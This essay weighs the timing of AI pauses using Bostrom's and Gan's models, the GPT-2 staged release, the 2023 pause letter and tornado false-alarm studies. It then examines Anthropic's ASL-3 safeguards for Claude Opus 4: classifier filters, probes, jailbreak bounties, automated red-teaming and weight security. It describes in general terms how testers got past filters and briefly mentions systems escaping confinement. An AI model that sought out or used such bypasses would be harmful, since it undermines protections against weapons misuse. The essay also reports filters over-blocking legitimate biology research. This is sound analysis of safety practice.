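Weighting each possible risk by its new probability gives an expected risk of about 20 percent after a pass and 80 percent after a fail. One pass is weak reassurance because it leaves a 7 percent chance that the true risk is 80 percent or more.

This calculation assumes the test happens the moment AGI arrives. In Bostrom's model, developers can run a test each time safety work has removed another fifth of the risk. At the rates in the first table, the first test comes about two months after AGI arrives. By then the expected risk has already fallen to 40 percent, and the result either lowers it to 24 percent or raises it to 64 percent. Once progress slows to 5 percent a year, removing another fifth of the risk takes more than four years.

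The best plan is then a rule for deciding whether to launch or wait based on the results so far. If AGI is available at once and the other rates are as in the first table, the average wait under the best rule is 1.4 years for a system that began at 1 percent risk and 8.9 years for one that began at 99 percent. Averaged over all seven starting risk levels, testing lengthens the wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent.

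Testing can also shorten the wait. If risk falls by 10 percent a year in Phase 2c instead of 5, testing cuts the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years. The risk at launch rises slightly, from 15.4 to 16.9 percent, but people are still better off on average because the safer systems reach them sooner.

Such a rule helps only if the developer can act on a bad result. Bostrom notes that decision-makers must be willing to base their decision on the test results. They must also have time left, because a company that has used up its lead before the first test may be unable to wait if its system fails. This gives a developer a reason to keep some months of its lead in reserve, a reason Gan's main model leaves out.

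### Ways a pause can go wrong

Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised Bostrom's paper in the newsletter *Import AI 445*, writing that slowing down might make sense "at the very end of the exponential" but is risky. Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. The first, which Davidson also raised, is that people may see no benefit from a pause that comes too early and resist a later one that would have helped.

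That is an argument about how people would react, and Bostrom does not measure the effect. Evidence would have to come from cases such as OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 in 2019 or the 2023 open letter calling for a pause.

Several other items on the list would also make later action harder. If campaigners call for a pause but none happens and no catastrophe follows, people may stop believing them. AI companies may band together and deprive safety researchers of money and influence. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances explosively afterwards and society has had less practice with weaker systems. A short pause may also become a permanent ban. Bostrom suggests this could happen without anyone intending it if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, because each new group would have its own reasons to wait.

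Bostrom also lists other dangers in seeking or imposing a pause. Poor regulation may add paperwork without making anything safer. Development may move to less careful companies or countries, or to the military if governments exempt national security. A campaign may sharpen competition between states, and a treaty may lead to cheating or accusations of cheating. A pause could cause a recession, radicalise some of its supporters or require a powerful system of enforcement. It would also prolong people's exposure to dangers that better AI could reduce. Bostrom grants, however, that even a failed campaign might raise money for safety research, as a milder alternative to pausing.

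One supporter of a pause commented on the forum copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that several of these items merely describe a pause that fails. That is true, but a developer has to decide whether to pause before it knows if the pause will succeed. The commenter also thought the warning about pausing too early may have been right for 2023 but was unlikely to be right for 2026.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes a similar view of when a pause is useful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because researchers could have done little with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or engage in significant deception or cheating. Amodei compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models a "gold mine" of insight into how to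 build AI well and what goes wrong otherwise. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for alignment.

This judgment calls for some caution because Amodei runs a company that a pause in 2023 would have held back. The judgment also covers only what researchers could have learned from the models, while Grace's case for an early pause rests largely on practice in pausing, which does not depend on how capable the models are. And Amodei wants to slow down before AGI arrives, during what Bostrom calls Phase 1.

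### Whose interests count

Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive, not those of future generations, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 if it arrives safely and stops ageing. Launching it at once raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent.

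Without this moral view, the case for hurrying and for keeping the pause short is much weaker. In the main versions of the model, waiting always lowers the risk from AI, so someone who cared only about avoiding extinction would keep waiting unless other dangers to humanity grew faster than the AI risk fell. Bostrom points out that in earlier work, which counted future generations, even very long delays could be best if they made extinction less likely. But the case for pausing late rather than early still holds, because it rests on the burst of safety progress. A developer that could pause for only a few months would still want to do so after AGI arrived, whatever its moral view.

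Even a modest concern for future people can make the best launch date much later. One commenter reran Bostrom's basic model, which has no phases, for people willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay before launch rose from 8 months to 11 years. By the model's formula, the longer delay lowers the risk at launch from about 19 to 6 percent.

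Another commenter objected that people would postpone the launch for ever if they repeated the calculation every year for those then alive. This does not happen in the basic model, because the risk is lower a year later, so the best remaining wait is about a year shorter.

Most published criticism of the paper concerns its moral starting point, the person-affecting view. In the forum discussion, Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people want things the calculation omits, such as happy lives for their children, a world that does not end and a world they can understand. Oliver Habryka argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it might be part of a more plausible view, and that it is worth knowing what it implies.

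Bostrom writes that the paper's analysis supports no particular policy by itself. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls this disclaimer a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown conclusions policymakers may well act on. His worry is reasonable, because the paper ends by offering "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a possible practical upshot. Häggström also objects that the paper does not mention consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

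Other writers reject the alternative, the longtermist argument that even a minuscule cut in the chance of extinction outweighs saving billions of lives through faster technology. The argument rests on the possibility that more than 10²³ people will live in future if humanity spreads through space. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* sets out this argument but does not accept it. A commenter on Bostrom's paper objected that the argument makes the billions of people now alive a rounding error.

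### Why Bostrom and Gan disagree

Gan builds on Bostrom's work, and Bostrom's phases led Gan to test what happens when research productivity rises. Gan still finds that an early pause is usually best. This differs from Bostrom's conclusion mainly because the two models make different assumptions about when a system is dangerous and when researchers learn fastest.

In Bostrom's model, AGI can cause a catastrophe only when someone launches it, so a developer can safely hold the finished system for a year and study it. In Gan's model, a system is dangerous for as long as it operates, and the last system is the most dangerous. By Gan's formulas, running that system for 3.6 months would carry about an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, even with extra safety research. This figure is for a model in ordinary use. Bostrom's assumption is closer to the truth if the developer can confine the system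 well, while Gan's is closer if the system can escape or the company's staff already rely on it for research.

In the basic form of both models, safety knowledge keeps its value, but researchers start to gain it quickly at different points. In Bostrom's model, risk falls by only 5 or 10 percent a year until AGI exists, then by 70 percent a year during the burst after it arrives. In Gan's model, once an AI system can automate software engineering, a year of safety research at the usual level removes 64 percent of all later hazard. Gan's early pause therefore takes place under conditions much like those of Bostrom's late one.

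Gan's test of a threefold rise in productivity does not resolve the difference with Bostrom, whose jump from 5 to 70 percent a year is more than a twentyfold rise in Gan's units. If Amodei is right that researchers are already learning a great deal from current models about making later ones safe, fast learning has begun before AGI, and a developer has less reason to save its whole lead until AGI arrives.

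## GPT-2 and the 2023 pause letter: did early alarms cost credibility?

Two episodes allow a rough check on Bostrom's warning that an early pause may turn people against a later one. In 2019 OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed a letter asking developers to stop training stronger models for six months. If these alarms came too early and damaged credibility, later warnings should have met more resistance.

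### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and the model could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent prose. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. On 14 February 2019, *Better language models and their implications* announced that OpenAI would publish only a much smaller version. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages.

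OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. It knew other researchers could reproduce the model, but it expected safety concerns to restrict publication more in future and wanted the field to have an actual case to discuss before then. In May it settled on "staged release", publishing larger versions one at a time and checking for harm in between.

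| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper |
| May | 355 million | 24% | Sample text from all four sizes, simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 52% | Report on the release |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Better detector, updated report |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI monitored for misuse between the stages of GPT-2's release. Staff watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. They found people with little technical skill talking about misusing GPT-2, but no sign that anyone was writing code to do it. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion, which had declined by mid-May, to the media attention that followed the February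 announcement. The alarm itself therefore seems to have drawn some of the interest that OpenAI was watching for.

Four outside institutions studied the larger models before the public had them. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain showed people fake news stories picked by hand from the models' best output. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66 percent of the time, compared with around 75 percent for the two larger models, which was close to the figure for real *New York Times* articles. Without this selection, going from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters made less difference than going from 355 million to 774 million, which gave some reason to think the last release would add little danger. At the Middlebury Institute, researchers trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and found that it could produce text consistent with a given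 ideology.

OpenAI found "minimal evidence of misuse" and published the full model. That finding is more limited than it seems, because the monitoring covered months in which the public had only the smaller versions, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not see what states or sophisticated criminals were doing. They also found that larger models' text was harder to detect, although their best detector still classified the full model's output with about 95 percent accuracy.

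The delay reduced OpenAI's lead very little, because the company held back publication and not its own research. It also didn't keep the technology scarce for long. A student in Munich reproduced GPT-2 but decided not to publish it, and a group at Brown University published a similar model in August, partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI gained a template for sharing models with outside researchers and experience in negotiating such agreements. It also identified gaps. For instance, it had been largely unable to find out how far other laboratories had got with their own versions, and it recommended better communication channels between companies.

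### Hype or practice

Many specialists thought the alarm was exaggerated. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic language researchers had reacted mostly negatively. They objected that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media coverage. The machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton, quoted in IEEE Spectrum, thought the most remarkable thing about the controversy was how "unremarkable" the technology was. Critics also complained that OpenAI had broken the field's custom of sharing models openly.

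The press deserved some of this anger. OpenAI had briefed journalists under an embargo, and The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* describes the burst of stories that followed about an AI too dangerous to release. OpenAI's own statement was much more tentative. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called one of the headlines overwrought but granted that GPT-2 was far better than earlier programs.

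Defenders of OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model said that caution over a fairly harmless model would prepare the field for a dangerous one. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* made this case in 2019, arguing that AI research could continue sustainably only if developers weighed misuse before release. Other developers followed OpenAI's example. Researchers at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington released GROVER, a model that writes fake news, in stages, and Hugging Face kept some of its language models private. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed adding outside audits to staged releases, with a neutral board to decide who gets early access.

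Staged release had limits. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) still lists it as a recommended tactic, but describes how Stability AI tried something similar with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 and lost control of the model when it leaked after 12 days. *Staged release*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the term has also become vaguer. In 2019 it meant publishing a weaker model before a stronger one and looking for problems in between.

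The clearest later example of GPT-2 being treated as a false alarm came from OpenAI itself. Fortune (2025) reported that the company, in a 2025 post on safety, treated its old fears of misuse as overblown and in effect sided with some of its former critics. Miles Brundage, who had led its policy research and helped write the 2019 report, accused it of rewriting its history. The dispute is about how to judge a precaution. The fears look excessive in hindsight, but in February 2019 nobody had seen the public use a model like GPT-2.

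Jack Clark, who worked on the release at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, drew a different lesson in 2024. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes him comparing policy to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but is unlikely to get the timing right. *GPT2 five years on* reproduces another passage, in which Clark prefers a few policies that would be good in any future to a confident bet on one model of the risk. He had come to distrust such bets while remaining concerned about the risk.

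### The six-month pause that nobody took

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories wrote that society had paused other potentially catastrophic technologies and could do so again. The letter gathered 31,810 signatures. The institute's newsletter listed among the signatories the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the leading machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio.

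No six-month pause followed, so the letter didn't reduce any developer's lead or give anyone the practice in pausing that Grace hopes an early pause would provide. It could still have damaged campaigners' credibility, since they had asked for urgent action, companies had carried on, and no catastrophe had come.

Some people who worry about AI now think a pause in 2023 would have been a mistake. Amodei thinks there was too little to learn from the models of the time, but he says so in an essay that calls for slowing down now. Someone can think an earlier call was premature without discounting the next one, especially if the reason it was premature no longer applies.

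Public opinion shows no sign of a backlash either. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in the summer of 2023, and was 50 percent in June 2025. These surveys can't show what the letter did, because they measure worry rather than support for a slowdown, and the rise also coincided with the spread of ChatGPT. Still, if the public had grown tired of warnings, worry would probably have fallen over this period.

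### What false tornado alarms do

Researchers have measured the effect of false alarms much more carefully for weather warnings than for AI warnings. About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, and the proportion varies from place to place, so researchers can compare places with different rates.

The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter used that variation in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), a study of American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio, roughly the typical difference between an area and the average, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 percent.

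They also found that false alarms and the length of advance warning affected casualties by about the same amount. A weather service that warned more readily would catch more tornadoes, but the added false alarms would roughly cancel the benefit. The Christian Science Monitor reported that forecasters later raised their threshold for warnings, which reduces false alarms but misses more storms. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit.

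Simmons and Sutter counted casualties but did not observe how people responded to warnings. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people within weeks of 17 tornadoes or warnings between 2008 and 2010 and asked what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have acted. They estimated that a county false-alarm ratio ten percentage points higher lowered the odds of taking any protective action by about 18 percent, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing by about 39 percent.

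Yet the same people did not seem to notice the false alarms. Almost two thirds rated them as rare or non-existent in their area. The county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict these ratings once the researchers controlled for other factors, and the ratings did not predict what people did, so it is unclear how false alarms could have changed their behaviour. Counties with many false alarms may also differ in other ways that affect whether people shelter, and only 11 percent of sampled households responded.

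Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect. They surveyed about 4,100 residents of the southeastern United States online in 2016 and matched the answers to county records. On average, 87 to 88 percent of the warnings in respondents' counties had been false, but people guessed about 39 percent. A county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether respondents had taken protective action. The margins of error exclude an effect as large as the main one Trainor and colleagues reported in 2015, so a small sample does not explain the disagreement. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. Fifty-eight percent said a false alarm would make them more likely to heed the next warning, although 44 percent said it would make them more critical. The study relies on people's own accounts of their behaviour, some of them about events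 long past.

Research on other hazards is just as divided. *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions*, a survey of 419 people in Japan after a tropical storm in 2023, found that perceived false alarms had no significant effect on whether people took protective action. An experiment at the University of Washington found that false alarms made people less willing to follow weather warnings. But *Bad weather warnings most effective if probability included*, from the Society for Risk Analysis, reported that the same work also found warnings did best when they gave a probability.

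How people interpret a failed warning may matter more than how many failed warnings they have heard. In the interviews by Trainor and colleagues, 41 percent described a false alarm as a well-founded warning of something that did not happen, while 35 percent described it as a warning issued without good reason, or even as a lie. Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026), in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems*, conclude from the research that people generally keep responding to warnings if they understand the basis for them. They think apparent tiredness with warnings is often distrust of the institutions that issue them.

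Staying silent can also damage trust. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* contrasts two volcanic crises. People later judged the 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière in the Caribbean to be justified, although the feared eruption never came. The failure to warn people before Nevado del Ruiz erupted in Colombia drew lasting criticism.

### From tornadoes to AI

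The tornado percentages do not carry over to AI. They describe people who receive frequent warnings, and AI has had only a handful of famous alarms. A tornado warning covers a set place and time, so everyone soon learns whether it was right. Nobody set a date for the dangers in the 2023 letter, so its signatories can still say that those dangers lie ahead. A developer that heeds an alarm also gives up months of revenue and lead, rather than the few minutes a household spends sheltering, and it employs people who can examine the evidence.

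False alarms are probably more damaging in AI than in weather forecasting. A weather service gains nothing by exaggerating a storm, but OpenAI was promoting its own model when it called it risky, and critics immediately pointed this out. A developer that wants people to believe its next warning has good reason to let outsiders check the evidence, as OpenAI began to do with its partners in 2019.

The finding about probabilities seems the most useful. OpenAI hedged its 2019 announcement heavily, but headlines turned it into a flat claim that GPT-2 was dangerous, the kind of claim people can later call false. A developer could state in advance how likely it thinks the harm is and what evidence would lead it to lift the restriction.

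### Later willingness to slow down

If early alarms had seriously reduced the willingness to act, the people who raised them should have found it hard to raise new ones. Amodei, who signed the 2019 announcement along with Clark, now runs one of the leading developers and argues publicly for slowing down. In 2025 OpenAI disowned its earlier fears about GPT-2, but in 2026 it still paused some of its own training.

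The alarms may still have damaged credibility. Models became far more capable between 2019 and 2026, and stronger evidence of danger could have outweighed a loss of trust. Developers might have slowed down sooner if nobody had raised the alarm over GPT-2. But the lack of a pause in 2023 does not show that GPT-2 had made people sceptical. Competition is enough to explain it, since no company could stop for six months without risking its position unless the others stopped too.

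The early alarms probably did little to reduce later willingness to act. The best evidence of damage is the reaction of academic researchers in 2019 and OpenAI's own change of mind, but OpenAI had a commercial reason to prefer the view that releasing models early is safe. The tornado research gives some reason to expect harm from a long run of false alarms, but much less reason to expect it from one or two. It would apply much better to a developer that restricted every new model over similar fears and found nothing each time.

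## Claude Opus 4: strong safeguards switched on before the need was proved

In February 2019 OpenAI published only a small version of GPT-2 and held back the larger ones for months because of a danger it could not demonstrate. In May 2025 Anthropic was similarly unsure whether its new model, Claude Opus 4, was dangerous, but it took a narrower precaution. It released the model with filters to block help with biological weapons and tighter security around the weights, which are the model's parameters. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the filters.

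### A trigger that Anthropic could not rule out

Anthropic's staged safety policy, which also contained its since-abandoned promise to pause, groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic had released all its earlier models under the second level, ASL-2, which includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests. One trigger for the third level, ASL-3, is a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the policy also requires ASL-3 when the company has not yet established that a model is well below this trigger.

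The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the trigger, but it had improved on test tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company then decided to put its next most advanced model under ASL-3, whether or not it had established the need by then. It wanted the safeguards ready before they became necessary and expected them to need several rounds of improvement. Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model from the same period, was well below the trigger.

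Anthropic was still testing Opus 4 when it released the model, and said it might return to ASL-2 if the results allowed. Such tests take longer the closer a model gets to the threshold for stronger safeguards. Without the safeguards, Anthropic would have had to delay the release until it finished testing, or break its own policy. So in this case the early safety work probably helped the company keep some of its lead.

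### Narrow measures first

ASL-3 consists of a deployment standard, which calls for robustness against persistent attempts at misuse, and a security standard for the weights. Anthropic drew the limits of both quite tightly:

| | Covered in May 2025 | Left out, or left for later |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons (filters) | Biological | Chemical, radiological and nuclear |
| Help | Long, detailed guidance | Single facts that are easy to find |
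| Ways round the filters | Methods that work on most questions in a field | Methods that work only now and then |
| Thieves | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, untargeted hacking by states | States that target Anthropic, insiders with access to the weights |

This is a graduated response, in which a developer deals with the nearest danger using measures that are fairly easy to put in place and leaves the harder ones for a later level. The limits on the filters follow from the view of weapons experts, who told the company that amateurs would need an AI model's help with many steps over a long time. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) puts this at dozens of questions over weeks or months. If they are right, a filter can work even if it lets an occasional answer through, as long as nobody can rely on getting the next one. Anthropic acknowledged that its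 protection is weaker if a small amount of guidance turns out to be enough.

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. An employee who wants access to the weights needs a physical key, a stated reason and a second person's approval, and the permission expires. The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights are very large files, so a thief would need a long time to copy them out, which gives staff longer to notice. This control was only preliminary in 2025, but to set it up, staff had to trace where data was leaving the company's systems, which helped them detect intrusions. Anthropic also saw it as a step towards cutting those systems off from outside networks if a later threat required that.

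### How the filters work

Each filter, called a constitutional classifier, starts from a written set of rules, its "constitution". For Opus 4, the rules described forbidden uses, possibly legitimate uses that come close to the danger, and clearly harmless uses. An AI model writes example conversations of each kind, and other programs rephrase and translate them to add variety. Anthropic then trains the filter on the results. In the first version, one filter checked the user's prompt, while another read the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway. The harmless examples are essential, according to *Constitutional Classifiers*, because they keep the filter from refusing too much. If the danger changes, staff can rewrite the rules, generate new examples and retrain the filter.

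Other developers can now use the same method. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a filter with freely downloadable weights. Its makers wrote the constitution before they generated any training examples, and their rules list legitimate contexts that the filter should not block, such as journalism, victim support and defensive analysis.

The newest version of Anthropic's system begins with a probe of the model's own computations. To write each token (a word or part of a word), a model computes a long list of intermediate numbers, called activations. The probe turns them into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

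*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*).

*a* is the list of activations, *w* a list of learned coefficients, *b* a constant, and σ a function that converts any number into a probability. The probe averages its scores over recent tokens so that one odd word does not trigger it. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate filter. The probe sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a full filter, and the system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the probe's and filter's scores.

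### What they cost

The added computation has fallen from 23.7 percent in early 2025 to about 1 percent. During that period, Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted a serious fault whenever a tester's method drew out harmful detail on more than five of eight test questions.

| Design | Computation, relative to the earlier pair | Serious faults per million test queries | Real traffic refused |
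|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of filters | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then large filter | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then filter | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

There is little doubt that computation fell sharply, but the other two columns need more careful reading. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives an 87 percent drop in wrongly refused requests, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent, but the 0.38 comes from the first paper. The earlier pair in the table wrongly refused only 0.073 percent, and the drop from that figure is about a third. Most of the improvement in refusals therefore seems to predate the newest design, unless it comes from a difference in how Anthropic measured them.

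The newest design's fault rate is based on one fault in about 198,000 attempts. At the earlier pair's rate, testers would have found between three and four, so the result is encouraging but could easily be luck. The designs also weren't all tested with the same questions and rewards. The more solid result is that nobody in some 1,700 hours of testing found a method that drew out answers to all eight questions in anything like the detail of an unguarded model.

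### What Anthropic learned from attackers

Anthropic has paid outsiders to look for faults since before Opus 4. It invited 405 people to the first large trial. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and found no method that worked in every case. One apparent success came from a fault in the software around the filter, which briefly kept sending text after the filter had been triggered, and a paper exercise would probably have missed this.

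Anthropic then challenged the public to get past its filters against chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past them on the first question, four got through all eight, each taking at least an estimated 33 hours. *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, by HackerOne, which ran the challenge, reports more than 300,000 chats and $55,000 in prizes, which is very little money for so much practice. The results don't carry over directly to Opus 4, because the filters Anthropic put into service were smaller and had to refuse fewer harmless requests.

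The company used the attacks it collected to repair its filters. In one experiment, staff took attacks from the first half of a testing period, had a model write many variations on them, and trained a new filter on the result. Attacks from the second half then succeeded 0.53 percent of the time, down from 11 percent. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and checking took another hour or two, though putting a new filter into service could take days. The new filter also wrongly blocked 21.5 percent of a set of advanced but harmless biology questions, up from 17.9 percent.

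With repairs this quick, Anthropic expected that a highly effective way round the filters would be publicly known on no more than 10 to 20 percent of days. That is a modest target for a safeguard against mass-casualty weapons, and it makes sense only if would-be attackers need help for weeks.

By 2026 the company could do much of this testing without people. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) reports that staff compared an automated attacker with the best entries from bounties held between April and September. Across eight questions and three generations of filters, the automated system won 23 of 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anthropic completed this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic needed the bounties to know that it had succeeded, because the human entries were the standard of comparison.

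Attackers have also been learning, since anyone with an account could study the filters from May 2025 onwards. Outsiders can't practise on a safeguard held in reserve. Anthropic expected people to develop methods suited to the new filters and did not predict whether attackers or defenders would improve faster. Expert testers outside the bounty scheme found methods that worked across most questions against the third design in the table, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, government testers from the United States and Britain built a system that improved a weak attack until it was effective. They passed the result to Anthropic, which an attacker with a similar system would not do.

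A developer can learn some of what public deployment would teach by testing a safeguard privately first. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a bounty on filters that the company had not yet deployed publicly. But a private trial can't show how often a filter disrupts ordinary customers' work, or what people try when they aren't paid to report it.

On balance, using the safeguards early seems to have left Anthropic better prepared for later risks. What attackers learned in 2025 was about filters that Anthropic has since redesigned, and a successful attack then gave access to a model that might not have been dangerous. By August 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Fable 5, that it believed could significantly help someone making a biological weapon. If it had deployed its first filters then, its early mistakes could have done much more harm.

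### The burden on biologists

The refusal rate is only 0.05 percent, but because the filters target dangerous biology, the people they wrongly stop are mostly those who ask about biology for good reasons. Cunningham and colleagues found that the low-compute probe, used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate filters did.

The burden grew with Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic released the model with almost all biology questions blocked. The system sent blocked questions to Opus 5, a less capable model. After several weeks of rewriting the rules and consulting experts, Anthropic cut these diversions by about 85 percent. People can now ask Fable 5 about lab results or symptoms with far fewer interruptions. Questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still go to Opus 5, so professional researchers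 and drug developers can't use the stronger model for their main work.

Anthropic replies that the alternative was to hold Fable 5 back from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the filter. That answer is good for programmers and lawyers, who got the model at once, but less satisfying for a virologist. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* points out that an honest scientist and a weapon-maker could ask many of the same questions. Better filters can therefore help only so much, because a company has to know who is asking to tell the two apart.

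Under ASL-3, Anthropic exempted some customers from the filters after checking their organisation and its security. It is now building a larger version of this scheme with the US government for its strongest models, and Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reports that the first participants have enrolled. Until many more do, the filters will continue to hinder biologists' work. Cheaper computation won't reduce this problem, which will probably grow again with each model that is more capable in biology.

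The episode suggests, though, that starting early gives a developer more options later. Anthropic could block nearly a whole subject on the day of release because it already had a working filter and a year's experience of adjusting it. A company without such a filter would have had to either delay the model or release it unprotected.

### Staff time

When Anthropic activated ASL-3, 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or closely related jobs, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent range it had anticipated in the standard. Not all of this staffing is due to acting early, since many of the controls are standard practice at other companies and also protect customers' data and trade secrets.

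Still, a safety team can run short of people. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (Anthropic, 2026), staff were due to finish the first phase of a study of extreme security, including isolated networks, by 15 May 2026. Anthropic moved the date to 30 September so that the same people could first work on a long list of ordinary security improvements. Critics of early measures fear this outcome, in which a nearer need takes resources from preparation for a later one.

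The harm appears to have been small. The company judged the ordinary improvements more valuable for safety, and it broadly completed the study by the new date, but without the physical security measures. In May, its staff doubted that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two. By October, they had run work in prototypes of these networks and planned to move some systems that serve models into isolated environments soon.

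Anthropic also argues that a public commitment creates effort that would not otherwise exist. It calls its policy a "forcing function" that got many departments to work on ASL-3 together. That fits Shlegeris's point that the amount of effort a developer puts into safety may not be fixed. Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's claim, because nobody can see what those employees would have done instead.

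### Thresholds too vague to confirm

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody could be certain whether Opus 4 had met the trigger or whether the safeguards met the standard. Anthropic thought it impossible to quantify the risk reliably, so it interpreted "robust" as requiring it to find the most likely routes to harm and put significant obstacles in them. It acknowledged that others might interpret the word more strictly, and it judged for itself that it had done enough.

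Anthropic could also change the standard. In the weeks before it released Opus 4, it revised which insiders its security rules had to protect against. According to the policy's list of changes, the earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new text excluded anyone who had standing access to systems that process the weights, or who could request that access. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, but a rule is a weak guarantee if the developer can relax it just before it applies.

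Holden Karnofsky had already answered the general complaint about vagueness in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024). He wrote that the realistic alternative to rough commitments was to do almost nothing until the science matured, which could take decades. He argued that developers should treat safety measures as they treat products, releasing an early version and improving it with use. He suggested that critics look at how often a company revises its rules and whether it resolves the questions it has listed as open. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

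The filters support his view fairly well, since each design addressed faults found in the last, but the triggers do not. In its 2026 announcement *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic conceded that after two and a half years of practice the triggers had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models knew enough biology to pass the readily available tests, but passing them was not enough to make a strong public case that the risk was high.

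Whether that matters depends on how burdensome the safeguard is. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes a perverse incentive in the old policy. If reaching a trigger means very burdensome measures or a pause, the company has a reason not to declare that it has reached it. The incentive was weak with Opus 4 because the filters were manageable and the company had already built them. It could therefore act on the mere possibility that they were needed.

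The same should hold for the next biological trigger, which concerns help that could let expert-backed teams cause far more deaths than Covid-19. Anthropic plans to meet it with protections at least as strong as today's, applied to a wider range of uses. But Anthropic left security against determined states for the higher levels, and by 2026 it thought it might be unable to meet those levels' requirements alone.

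## Anthropic's promise to pause, made in 2023 and dropped in 2026

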